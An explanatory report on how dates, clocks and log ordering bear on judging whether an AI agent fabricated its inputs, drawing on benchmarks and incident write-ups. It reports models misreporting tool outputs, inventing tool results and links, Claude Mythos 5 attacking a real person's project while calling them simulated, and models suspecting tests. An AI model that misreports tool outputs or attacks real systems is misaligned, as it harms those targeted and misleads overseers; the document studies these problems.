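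The agent can check the computer's clock, but that may be wrong too. Many agents run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that its operator can save and restart later. Proxmox's *sync guest time on resume and snapshot of saved state* (2026), a proposed change to its software for running such machines, warns that a restarted machine may have a stale clock. Prisma describes a setting in Firecracker, a similar program, that moves the clock forward when the machine restarts. Without such a correction, an agent paused on Monday and restarted on Thursday could run a real date command and get Monday's date.

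Even with the right date, an agent may treat an old result as current. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations in which the user asked again, after a pause, about something the agent had already looked up. Human judges decided whether the agent should answer from the old result or look it up again. For example, a stock price needs to be checked again after a few minutes, but a published regulation usually doesn't.

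Each model's score was the average of its success rates on the cases that needed a new look and on those that didn't, so guessing would score about 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing, they mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Detailed examples in the prompt helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but most of the other models improved little or not at all. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

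### Old pages and old search results

Websites and browsers often keep a cached copy of a page to avoid fetching it again. If a tool returns a copy from last year, the agent may report last year's news as today's, even though the page is real.

Search tools can have the same effect. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave agents a Google search limited to pages from before a chosen date. They asked the agents to fill in missing words in a scientific paper's abstract, with the cutoff set three years before the paper was published, at publication, or three years after. They note that copyright, paywalls and local policies can limit a search to older material in practice.

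The limit mattered less for the stronger models. With half the words missing, whichever date the researchers chose, GPT-4o's versions scored 0.91 to 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-3.5's scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, but they were not always higher for newer pages. These models are now old, and the test measured text quality, not whether an agent mistook old information for new.

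The agents also tended to change the date limit themselves, so the researchers had to forbid this in the instructions. So when a search returns nothing recent, an investigator should check the dates in both the request and the results.

### Memories that no longer hold

An agent's notes can be out of date even if they were accurate when written. For example, Alice lost her administrator status, but the memory product never received that update. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a different problem, in which the agent has the new information but has to work out that an older memory no longer holds.

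In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant should realise that the user has stopped cycling, even though the user never says so. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In half, the new remark is about the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives, and in the rest it is about something that affects that fact, as the broken leg affects cycling.

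Each scenario has three questions. The table gives examples and the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models that worked directly from the chat history.

| Kind of question | Example | Score when the same fact changed | Score when a related fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that it does | How should the user maintain the bike they ride every day? | 30% | 14% |
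| Depends on it without mentioning it | How should the user travel to work this week? | 71% | 55% |

Gemini averaged 55.2% and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. Both did worst on questions worded as if the old fact were still true. Users often word requests this way, so a model that can recognise an outdated memory when asked about it may still act on that memory in ordinary use.

Adding a memory product rarely helped. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% alone, 8.3% with mem0, and 17.8% with LightMem, the best existing product tested. LightMem usually found the newer remark but kept the older one as if both were true. Chao and colleagues built a system that checks old memories whenever new information arrives, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 68.0%, though on their own benchmark.

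Language models wrote the scenarios and another model graded the answers, although human experts reviewed every scenario and the model's grades matched human grades 95.8% of the time. Some scenarios may also be debatable. In one example from the paper, a user who lives in Portland finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that they have moved, but they could be on holiday. The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

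In all these scenarios, the outdated memory came from something the user really said. If an agent plans a cycling route for someone with a broken leg, a reader who sees only the last few messages might think the agent had made up the user's bicycle. The earlier chat would show that the user had mentioned it.

### Tests with simulated dates

Researchers often test agents in sessions with made-up dates. For example, GPT-4o chose a plausible starting time for each of Cheng and Soltani Moakhar's conversations, so that a hotel booking, say, was for a future date. The researchers then estimated how long a person would take to read and type each message, and how long the model would take to reply. They allowed about one second for each tool.

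Finally, they made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long pause before the last question. The same words therefore appear with three different times. The model under test received all these messages and times, so it did not invent them, although the events they describe never took place.

An unlabeled log from such a test could look like a forgery. It might show a model answering questions months before its release, or a file whose contents are much older than the file itself. An investigator who finds dates like these needs to know whether the session was a test before asking whether the agent made anything up.

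### When the agent changes a real date

An agent can also receive a date and report a different one. In *57 Is Actually 15*, a programmer gave small language models a rigged calculator and a rigged clock. The calculator returned 57 for 10 + 5, but the model reported 15. The clock returned "Monday, November 26, 2153 at 11:18:19 AM UTC", and the model kept the weekday, day, month and time but changed the year to 2024.

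This answer contains evidence that the model had checked the clock, though a user who saw only the answer might think it hadn't. The date 26 November falls on a Monday in 2153 but fell on a Tuesday in 2024. The model had changed the year and kept the weekday, so it gave a date that never existed.

The rigged year was 128 years ahead of the real one, which puts the test in 2025, so the model's correction was out of date as well as wrong. When the user later asked about the calculator, the model repeated its own answers but added that the tool had returned 57 and 242, which were still in its context.

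The post gives single exchanges, not a count over many runs. Its author used Llama 3.1 8B and similar small models, and thinks hosted services such as Claude and GPT-4 do this less "blatantly" because of their safeguards, but didn't test that explanation. A year more than a century away is also an extreme case, and a model might well accept a clock that was wrong by a few months.

Larger models make mistakes about the time of day, usually because nobody has told them the time. Kubiak complains of "good morning" greetings at four in the afternoon. In May 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of Reddit users had described Claude telling them to rest. One said Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and suggested continuing "in the morning".

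Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the habit "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. Outside experts suggested that Claude was repeating a common phrase from its training data, or that it tended to wrap up when its context was nearly full. Nobody has established the cause, but the users and their messages were real, so a remark about the wrong time of day is poor evidence that an agent has invented its context.

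### Which event happened first?

A log can put real events in an impossible order because its times come from different clocks. The computer scientist Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to define the order of events without any clocks. His definition applies to processes, programs whose own events occur one after another, that communicate by sending messages. An event *a* happened before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

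1. *a* and *b* belong to the same process, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. *a* → *c* and *c* → *b* for some other event *c*.

An agent's request to a tool happens before the tool's result, because the tool must receive the request before it can respond. Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other in this sense. For example, when two tools run at the same time without communicating, one may finish first by the clock, but neither could have affected the other.

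If *C*(*a*) is the time that a clock gives to event *a*, good clocks should satisfy what Lamport calls the Clock Condition:

if *a* → *b*, then *C*(*a*) < *C*(*b*)

Two events can be concurrent even if one has an earlier time than the other, so a sensible order of times doesn't prove that one event led to the other.

Real clocks can break this condition because no two run at exactly the same speed. Lamport gives a typical error of about one part in a million for the quartz clocks in computers. At that rate, a clock would be three seconds off after about 35 days. Most servers correct their clocks over the network, which can bring them within about a millisecond of each other, according to Packt's *clock skew adjustment*, part of a book on tracing requests between computers.

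Much larger errors still occur. In *clock drift* (2021), a user of the hosting company Fly.io found that a program's clock was off by 1.16 seconds. The clocks on users' own devices can be even less accurate, because people can set them by hand. tianpan.co's *The Trace Timeline Whose Timestamps Were Stamped by the Client Clock* (2026) describes a log that shows an AI model starting work 800 milliseconds before the user pressed "send". The user's browser had supplied one time and a server the other.

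### A result before its request

Suppose an agent's computer has the right time, but the clock on the server that runs its tools is three seconds behind. The agent sends a request at 14:00:05.0. Messages take 0.1 seconds in each direction, and the tool takes one second to produce a result.

| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the request | 14:00:05.0 | 14:00:05.0 |
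| Server receives the request | 14:00:05.1 | 14:00:02.1 |
| Server sends the result | 14:00:06.1 | 14:00:03.1 |
| Agent receives the result | 14:00:06.2 | 14:00:06.2 |

In the log, the server sends the result 1.9 seconds before the agent asks for it. The result actually came 1.1 seconds after the request, but the server's clock was three seconds behind the agent's. Someone who suspected the agent of making up the result could easily take this as proof.

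The order of messages can reveal the size of a clock error. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google uses this order. One computer always sends a message before another receives it, which gives an earliest and a latest possible time for events on the server.

In the example, suppose the server's clock is *d* seconds slow. The server received the request *d* seconds after 14:00:02.1, which cannot be earlier than 14:00:05.0, so *d* is at least 2.9. It sent the result *d* seconds after 14:00:03.1, which cannot be later than 14:00:06.2, so *d* is at most 3.1. An investigator could work this out without knowing the true time. If the same correction fits the server's other records, a slow clock is a good explanation for the impossible sequence.

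Some log viewers make corrections like this automatically. tianpan.co warns that they may change the times without any notice, and that the assumptions behind the corrections often fail for AI models, whose replies take much longer than most requests between computers. A corrected log may be wrong even when it looks orderly.

Sometimes two events are connected by something that happened outside the computers. In an example from Lamport, someone makes a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on a different computer. The second request may get the earlier timestamp, and the system has no record of the call. Similarly, a deletion may appear before its approval in an agent's log if a manager approved it by phone and typed up the decision later.

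### Time zones and missing years

Even accurate clocks can seem to disagree if a log omits the time zone. In *When Time Lies*, Simon, who teaches computer security at the SANS Institute, gives an example in which three machines record the same event. A web server on the American Pacific coast logs it at 01:59:50, a British firewall at 09:59:50 and a monitoring system in India at 15:29:50.

In January, all three times are the same moment, 09:59:50 in UTC, the international reference time. In July, American and British clocks are an hour ahead of winter time, so their events happened at 08:59:50 UTC, an hour before the Indian one. For a few weeks each March, the United States has changed its clocks but Britain hasn't, so only the American event is an hour earlier. An analyst who assumes the wrong season may put a result an hour before its cause.

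Time zone rules can also change. British Columbia stopped changing its clocks in March 2026 and now stays seven hours behind UTC all year. A computer there that still uses the old rules will show local time an hour slow from 1 November. Leap seconds, which timekeepers occasionally add to UTC, cause problems much more rarely. Some computers handle the extra second by moving the clock back, so a later event can get an earlier timestamp.

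BSD syslog, an older log format that is still common, records the month, day and time but not the year or time zone. An agent that reads a line dated "9 November" has to work out the year. If it chooses 2025 when the line is from 2026, it dates a real event a year too early. Some firewalls record only the time since they last restarted.

### Records in the wrong order

Software may log an event when it ends rather than when it begins. Suppose an agent starts two tool calls at 10:00:00, one to publish a new version of a website and one to check which version is online. The check takes a second and finds the old version, while publishing takes thirty seconds. If the log adds each call when it finishes, the check comes first, and the agent seems to have checked its work before doing it. The agent actually started both at once, and the log lists them in the order they finished.

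Delays in collecting records can have a larger effect. Many systems save records on each machine and send them in batches to a central store. Sigelman and colleagues report that in Google's Dapper, half the records arrived within 15 seconds. About three quarters of the time, 98% arrived within two minutes, but at other times the slowest took many hours. These figures come from one company in 2010, and delays in today's agent software may be quite different.

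Suppose a user approves a deletion at 14:00 and the agent carries it out at 14:05. The central log receives the record of the deletion at once, but doesn't receive the record of the approval until 17:00. Someone who reads the log at 15:00 will find no approval and may conclude that the agent invented it. Someone who later sorts the log by arrival time will see the approval almost three hours after the deletion. The 17:00 timestamp is correct, but it shows when the record arrived, not when the user gave approval. A charter that combines the place of a grant with the date of writing similarly puts correct details of two different events together.

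### What an impossible order proves

Suppose a log gives a test result an earlier time than the request to run the test. If the result came from that request, the request happened first and, under the Clock Condition, should have the earlier time. So either the log is wrong about when or in what order the events occurred, or the result did not come from that request.

The log may be wrong because a clock was off, a batch of entries arrived late, or a summary changed a date during compaction. If the log's times and order are right, the agent may have invented the result, but the software may also have attached a real result from an earlier test to the wrong request. If an effect really is recorded before its cause, some recorded time, order or origin must be false, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which one.

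## Can an agent tell from dates whether its own inputs are real?

An agent that checked the dates in its context might catch an invented message before acting on it. It could also ask the user straight away, which an investigator reading the log a week later can't always do. But the agent would be judging those dates with a model whose training data ends at a cutoff, and such models sometimes misclassify real events as invented.

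### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. Its pre-training data ended in 2024, and it rejected the date he gave. According to BusinessGhana, whose account relies on Karpathy's posts on X, he showed the model news articles, images and Google search results. It accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

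The news was real, so those details can't have shown that the images were fake. Gemini had already concluded that the images must be fake, and then found faults in them. Valla made a similar mistake when he mocked a forger for words that a copyist had garbled.

Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on Gemini's search tool. Once he switched it on, the model confirmed the date and the headlines he had shown it, including a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and replied, "My internal clock was wrong." It accepted the results from its own tool although it had not accepted the ones Karpathy supplied. This is partly reasonable, because a user can forge a screenshot more easily than the output of a search tool.

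### Real news as satire or simulation

Access to search did not always solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (Kaufman, February 2026) includes excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about ordinary questions. The search results were real, but the model kept trying to explain them some other way.

| Subject of the question | How the reasoning explained the results |
|---|---|
| Who leads the US Department of War | Satire or an "alternate reality" |
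| The leading language models | "Fictional projections", although GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were already in use |
| The vice president hosting a talk show from the White House | Simulated results, meant to test the model |
| The most surprising events of 2026 so far | Perhaps a wrong clock, a request for predictions or a "testing mode" |

Gemini still named the right person as head of the Department of War, and Kaufman found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. The main problem he saw was that it spent time treating the present as a hypothetical, which someone who read only the answers might never have noticed.

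The question about 2026 carried a greater risk. In its reasoning, Gemini treated the question as a request for a forecast written as current news, so it looked up scheduled events. If one of them had been cancelled, an answer based on the schedule could have reported an event that never happened.

*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes another case in which disbelief about the date may have led to invention. In this post, a user was converting a website with a Gemini coding agent. The agent offered to add links supporting some statements about a war, but the links led nowhere. It then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. The agent gave this explanation afterwards, and it may be no more reliable than the links. The user got good, current links from Gemini's own website, so the coding agent may not have searched.

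### Why real events look like anachronisms

Suppose an input reports that an event happened on date *e*. If *n* is the present date, the report is impossible only when the event lies in the future:

*e* > *n*

In these cases, Gemini's reasoning was closer to a different test, which compares the event with the training cutoff *c*:

*e* > *c*

The second test wrongly rejects every real event between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present, so false alarms become more frequent over time even if the model doesn't change. Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, which Tabbit reproduces, give the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. For a model with that cutoff, the period of wrongly rejected events was about 10 months in November 2025, 13 months in February 2026 and 23 months in December 2026.

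A model could do even worse if it relied on its own estimate of its training cutoff, which may be too early, as Pęzik and colleagues found with Grok-4.

This error is a particular problem for detecting invented inputs. If an agent's inventions tend to come from its training period, they will look normal to it, while a real message about last week's news will look strange. The agent that invented posts from X made this error when it dismissed 2026 as simulated.

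One remedy is to give the model the date. Google's suggested instructions do this ("Remember it is 2026 this year") and also state the cutoff, so the model can compare the two. But a stated date may not affect everything a model writes, as van Adrichem and colleagues found with verb tenses.

An agent can also mistake a real input for a false one for reasons unrelated to its date. Churchill (2026), in *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, describes a news filter at his company, Workloft Labs. On 29 August 2026, the filter picked out Anthropic's announcement of a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory and factory equipment. A second agent, reviewing the filter's choices, called the announcement a probable hallucination because hardware seemed an odd subject for Anthropic and because it doubted a claim that an agent had cut the time needed to re-lock a quantum computer's laser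 from 150 seconds to 6. The announcement was genuine and had come out two days earlier.

Churchill argues that when a model sounds certain that something is made up, its certainty often reflects ignorance. One incident can't establish this, but *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives a similar example involving a much older event. Asked to check the winning numbers from a lottery draw more than twenty years earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "False" without giving different numbers. It reasoned that such specific numbers were probably "a fabricated test of hallucination or accuracy".

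### How training affects disbelief

Every model has a training cutoff, but some express doubt about the date much more often than others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026). The researchers used 800 prompts to ask models to summarise documents dated 2026, and counted how often a model's reasoning or answer expressed doubt that it was 2026.

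The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of another model, Olmo 3, changing only the example responses between runs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the fine-tuned model's output still expressed doubt about the date. These doubts largely disappeared when the responses came from Olmo 3's original training data, or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The base model's training cutoff was the same every time, so the cutoff alone can't explain the doubts.

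Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date more often than the models trained on its responses did, so a newer version of Gemini still had the problem.

For 734 of the prompts, Gemini's response or Olmo's mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to just these prompts with Olmo's removed the doubts, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. This suggests that removing examples of disbelief isn't enough, and that the model may also need examples that handle recent dates correctly.

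The team calls its work an informal update, and the experiments cover one base model. The problem also occurs outside Google's models. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader reports a quick test in which responses from Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than those from Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

### Dates as a sign of a test

If a model treats the date as impossible, it needs another explanation for its input, and a test is an obvious one. When Kaufman asked Gemini about the vice president, the prompt correctly gave the date as 12 February 2026. Gemini's reasoning cited the date as further evidence that the search results were simulated.

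*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an AI newsletter post, describes the same reaction. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but Gemini treated it as part of the evidence that the context was invented, and decided to edit a nonfiction article as "a purely fictional scenario". Its reasoning also treated OpenAI's GPT-5 as imaginary and, in another chat, denied that Gemini 3 existed.

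Google DeepMind's experiment gives a little evidence about how doubting the date is related to suspecting a simulation. For 2,327 of its 10,000 prompts, at least one response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping these responses affected doubts about the date no more than the researchers would have expected from swapping that many examples at random. So talk of simulations in training did not seem to be a special cause of disbelief about dates, even if a strange date can make a model suspect a simulation later.

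Suspecting that real inputs are fake can have serious consequences. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person's software project and described the person as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later put models back in the same situation, asked whether the person was real, and collected 15 kinds of invalid reason for saying the person was not.

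One of these reasons, given in 12% of responses, was that the date was 2026. Mythos 5 cited "future-dated timestamps (2026)", but it had been in use since June 2026, so a real system would have produced the same timestamps. A far more common reason, given in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file.

Newer models may be better at recognising inputs that really are false. Järviniemi and colleagues ran another set of hacking exercises in which an AI simulator made up all the tool results. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models, including Mythos 5.

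The exercises had no matching runs with real tools, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have called real results fabricated too. They also don't show that dates revealed the simulation. Models sometimes suspect a simulation during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that put the rate at 0.76% of internal traffic, and they conclude that a model saying it is in a simulation is not strong evidence by itself.

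### What an agent can check for itself

An agent with tools can call a clock, search the web or look through its own history for the message it thinks it received, instead of relying on its memory of the world. A single request for Anthropic's page answered the question for Churchill. In an earlier case at his company, a panel of models unanimously rejected a real research finding because its dates looked like science fiction. After the company gave the panel the current date, the false rejections stopped.

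Agents can correct larger mistakes too. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of hacking exercises that a faulty set-up had connected to the real internet. One of its unreleased models spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica. It later realised this was wrong and stopped its attack. But when Anthropic reran parts of the session, the model usually continued the attack, so the correction may have been luck.

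An agent can also withdraw an invented claim. therealjhuber's agent did so twice after searching the files for an attack and finding nothing. The search helped because the agent was comparing the claim with text it had not just written. It would have worked equally well if the claim had contained a plausible date.

### Checks that rely on the same context

A clock helps only if the model accepts the date it shows. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that the model blamed dates in 2025 on a faulty computer clock in its reasoning. Mythos 5 similarly cited a "simulated clock" when Anthropic asked how likely its target was to be real.

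Comparing independent sources can fail in the same way. In about 1% of the responses that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, the model described agreement between GitHub and other sources on dates in mid-2026 as a sign of a high-quality imitation. The researchers point out that a lack of contradictions is evidence against a simulation. A model that treats both agreement and disagreement as signs of forgery cannot use comparisons to confirm that an input is genuine.

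The rest of the context can also change how a model interprets a piece of evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from one of its incidents, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this in its reasoning for only about 1% of them, and had described 72% as part of a simulation. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the system was real, while the original model sometimes didn't address this, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the history had a strong effect.

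A developer might ask a fresh copy of the model to judge a suspicious message. The copy wouldn't be influenced by the agent's earlier conclusions, but it also wouldn't have the agent's history, so it would need a reliable record from outside the agent to tell whether the message had ever arrived.

Questioning the agent is no substitute for such a record. When the user challenged Gemini 2.5 about the date, it apologised for its "complete error" but did not correct it, describing 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now". Anthropic found that the wording of a question also affected the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note. An agent that disowns a message may be responding to the challenge rather than to new evidence about where the message came from.

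The evidence from a check is sometimes invented too. In one of the institute's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 examined GitHub's security certificate, judged the signature genuine, and concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, but the simulator had made up the certificate as well. Claude Opus 5 noted in its reasoning that a successful certificate check might have been "itself synthesized". An agent that invents tool results could also invent a clock's output.

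Developers could train agents to be more suspicious of odd dates, but stale dates, time zone errors and late log entries are common in real sessions. An agent that stopped for all of them would often interrupt legitimate work, and one that judged dates by its training cutoff would also stop for ordinary news from after that date. In the comment on Google DeepMind's post, the reader also describes a much more extreme case of suspicion in AI Village, a public experiment with long-running agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that an adversary was manipulating its environment, and wrote of "reality fabrication" and "psychological warfare".

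Training a model to accept every date would create the opposite problem, because it might then accept a planted message with an impossible date. Under a narrower rule, the agent would compare dates with the clock and with other times in the session, but never with its training cutoff. If it found a conflict, it would look for the original message before deciding whether to trust it.

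## How strong is the evidence of an anachronism?

Finding the original message would settle the matter, but people may have to decide whether to undo an agent's work before anyone has found it or after the log that held it has expired. They then have to judge how much a wrong date should raise their suspicion, which they can do with a standard statistical method.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio compares how often a sign appears in invented inputs with how often it appears in genuine ones. Let *H* be the claim that the agent invented the input, and *E* the sign, such as a stale date:

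LR = P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

The vertical bar means "given". If stale dates are equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and finding one isn't evidence either way. A ratio above 1 supports invention, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

The ratio is not the chance that the agent invented the input. That chance also depends on how likely invention was before anyone noticed the date, which statisticians call the prior probability. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds:

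odds after seeing *E* = odds before seeing *E* × LR

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

Forensic document examiners use the same ratio. For a disputed signature, they estimate how probable its features would be if the named person had signed, and how probable they would be if someone else had. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends reporting evidence this way. The examiner reports the ratio and leaves the prior to the court, which has heard the other evidence. The work could be divided similarly for an agent's log, since the people who run the agent are more likely than an outside expert to know, for example, that a tool had been failing all morning.

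### Three cases with made-up numbers

All percentages in the table below are illustrative, not measured. In every case, the agent is assumed to invent 2% of the inputs it acts on.

| What the investigator finds | Share of invented inputs | Share of genuine inputs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stale date | 30% | 6% | 5 | About 9% |
| An identifier that encodes an impossible time | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | About 80% |
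| No stale date | 70% | 94% | 0.74 | About 1.5% |

A stale date raises the odds that the agent invented an input from 1:49 to 5:49, which is a probability of 5 ÷ (5 + 49), or about 9%. For example, out of 10,000 inputs, the agent invented 200, and 60 of those have a stale date. The other 9,800 are genuine, and 588 of them have one too. Invented inputs are five times as likely to have a stale date, but more than nine out of ten inputs with stale dates are genuine because there are so many more genuine inputs.

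The second case resembles the invented posts from X whose numbers decoded to the wrong year. Here 40 invented inputs have the impossible identifier, against about 10 genuine ones, so the odds that such an input is invented become 200 to 49, a probability of about 80%. Concluding that the input is 99.9% certain to be invented because only 0.1% of genuine inputs look like this would ignore the prior. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

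The third case shows why finding no stale dates is only weak evidence that an input is real. Of the 200 invented inputs, 140 have no stale date, so passing the check lowers the chance of invention only from 2% to about 1.5%. The check doesn't apply to a message such as "Please deploy", which contains no date.

The prior can matter as much as the ratio. Suppose a tool has just returned nothing, the agent reports a result anyway, and we estimate from experience that 20% of such results are invented. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, and the same stale date raises the chance of invention to 56% instead of 9%.

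Experiments suggest that the prior does vary this much with the circumstances. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, then made the tool fail. They called an answer dishonest if it gave a value the tool's output couldn't support, or blamed a rule or limitation that didn't exist. Under their main prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the answers were dishonest.

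Across all the kinds of failure, adding one sentence to the instructions that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. Some of these answers only repeated the damaged output, so the figures aren't rates of invented inputs, and the model is old. But an investigator who finds a wrong date just after a tool has failed without reporting an error has good reason to start with a higher prior that the agent invented its input.

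### Several dates with one cause

Suppose a suspicious message contains three stale dates, one in its heading, one in a file name and one in a deadline. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the dates are independent evidence. If they were, the combined ratio would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which would raise a 2% chance to 72%.

The multiplication is right only if the dates are independent, meaning that one stale date doesn't make the next more likely except through whether the agent invented the message. That often fails. If the software gave the agent yesterday's date at the start of the session, the agent may have copied it into all three places. The ratio for the second date has to take the first into account:

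P(*E*₂ | *E*₁ and *H*) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁ and not *H*)

If a second stale date follows the first 95% of the time in both invented and genuine messages, this ratio is 1. The three dates are then no stronger evidence than one, and the chance of invention stays at about 9%.

Signs of different kinds are more likely to be independent. A wrong clock could cause a stale date but probably not a reference to a file that never existed, although a badly written summary could cause both.

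### Searching until something looks odd

A long session contains hundreds of dates, version numbers, identifiers and durations. Suppose an investigator examines 100 of them, and each has a 1% chance of looking odd by accident. The chance of finding at least one odd detail in a session where the agent invented nothing is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Most genuine sessions would produce at least one odd detail, so an investigator who stops at the first and calls it a one-in-a-hundred coincidence is badly wrong.

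Alphonse Bertillon, a French police expert, made this mistake in the 1890s when he examined a memorandum offering military secrets to Germany, which the French army had accused Captain Alfred Dreyfus of writing. Bertillon thought the positions of repeated words showed that the writing was artificial. He found four coincidences, gave each a probability of 0.2, and multiplied them to get 0.0016. In a letter read out at Dreyfus's second trial in 1899, the mathematician Henri Poincaré objected that 0.0016 was the chance of four coincidences in four attempts. Bertillon had looked for them in 26 places, and Poincaré put the chance of finding four at about 0.7.

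An investigator can avoid the problem by writing down the checks before opening the log, then running the same checks on sessions known to be genuine. If the checks turn up something odd in 80% of sessions with invented context and 63% of genuine ones, an odd result is only weak evidence of invention, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

### Comparing invention with only one alternative

The denominator of the ratio, P(*E* | not *H*), has to cover every other way the sign could arise. An investigator who considers only one of them, usually a genuine message in an accurate log, will almost always overestimate the strength of the evidence.

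Suppose a log shows a tool's result before the request for it, and that this happens with 20% of invented results but only 0.01% of genuine ones when the clocks are right. The likelihood ratio is 2,000, so a 2% prior probability that the result is invented rises to about 98%.

Now suppose that 1% of genuine results come from a server with a slow clock, and that half of these appear before their requests. The share of all genuine results in an impossible order is then

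0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.5%. The ratio falls to 39 and the chance of invention to about 44%. The slow clock affects only one genuine result in a hundred, but it accounts for nearly all the genuine results in an impossible order. Late log entries, old copies of web pages and faulty summaries belong in the same sum.

Real tools can also return impossible values. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop's system that reports negative stock because its records are behind. The paper's experiments planted faults of this kind in simulated tools, so that the output had the right format but a wrong value. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of the tasks when every tool worked, but only 7% when a tool gave one wrong output and 9% when it kept doing so. A prompt that warned about failures raised the last two figures to 43% and 34%. Since agents often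 fail to deal with such outputs, an impossible value in an agent's report may well have come from a real tool.

### How well surface signs of invention work

The rates in the worked cases are made up because nobody appears to have published real ones for dates. The closest measurement is of other surface signs and comes from *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026), which describes an agent built for engineers who print metal parts with a laser. The agent gets its predictions, such as how much molten metal will spatter, from a set of tools.

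In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 ran through 145 requests five times each with its tools removed and its instructions unchanged. It did not say in any of the 725 runs that it had no access to the tools. In 80.4% of runs, it wrote an imitation tool call as ordinary text. Most of these runs ended there, and only 17.5% of all runs went on to an invented result, such as a "spatter index" of 1.41. The 17.5% figure is the relevant one here because it counts invented inputs, whereas a tool call is the agent's own output.

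They then tested a filter on answers written when no tool had returned anything usable. It checked for two things: the formatting of a tool call and a value in the units that the real tools use. The filter blocked 82% of the answers. But the instructions required the model to use its tools for every number, which probably encouraged it to imitate them, so the researchers tried two other prompts.

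| Prompt | Share of all answers the filter blocked | Share of answers it caught among those that didn't admit the tools were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 82% | 98% |
| Neutral description of the agent's role | 12% | 14% |
| Instruction to say so if no tool was available | 11% | 5% |

With the neutral prompt, the model stopped writing fake tool calls, but it still invented predictions, verdicts or recommended settings for 90% of the requests that needed a tool. These inventions no longer contained the marks that the filter checked for.

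Extra rules raised the figure in the last column from 14% to 62% for the neutral prompt, but only from 5% to 11% for the last prompt. Many of the answers that still got through gave a verdict in words. A rule against such verdicts would also have blocked 17 of 29 legitimate answers.

How often stale dates appear in invented messages could depend just as much on the prompt, since an agent whose prompt includes the right date can copy it onto a message it invents. If so, stale dates have no single likelihood ratio, and a ratio from one product might be useless for another.

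### What the labelled collections record

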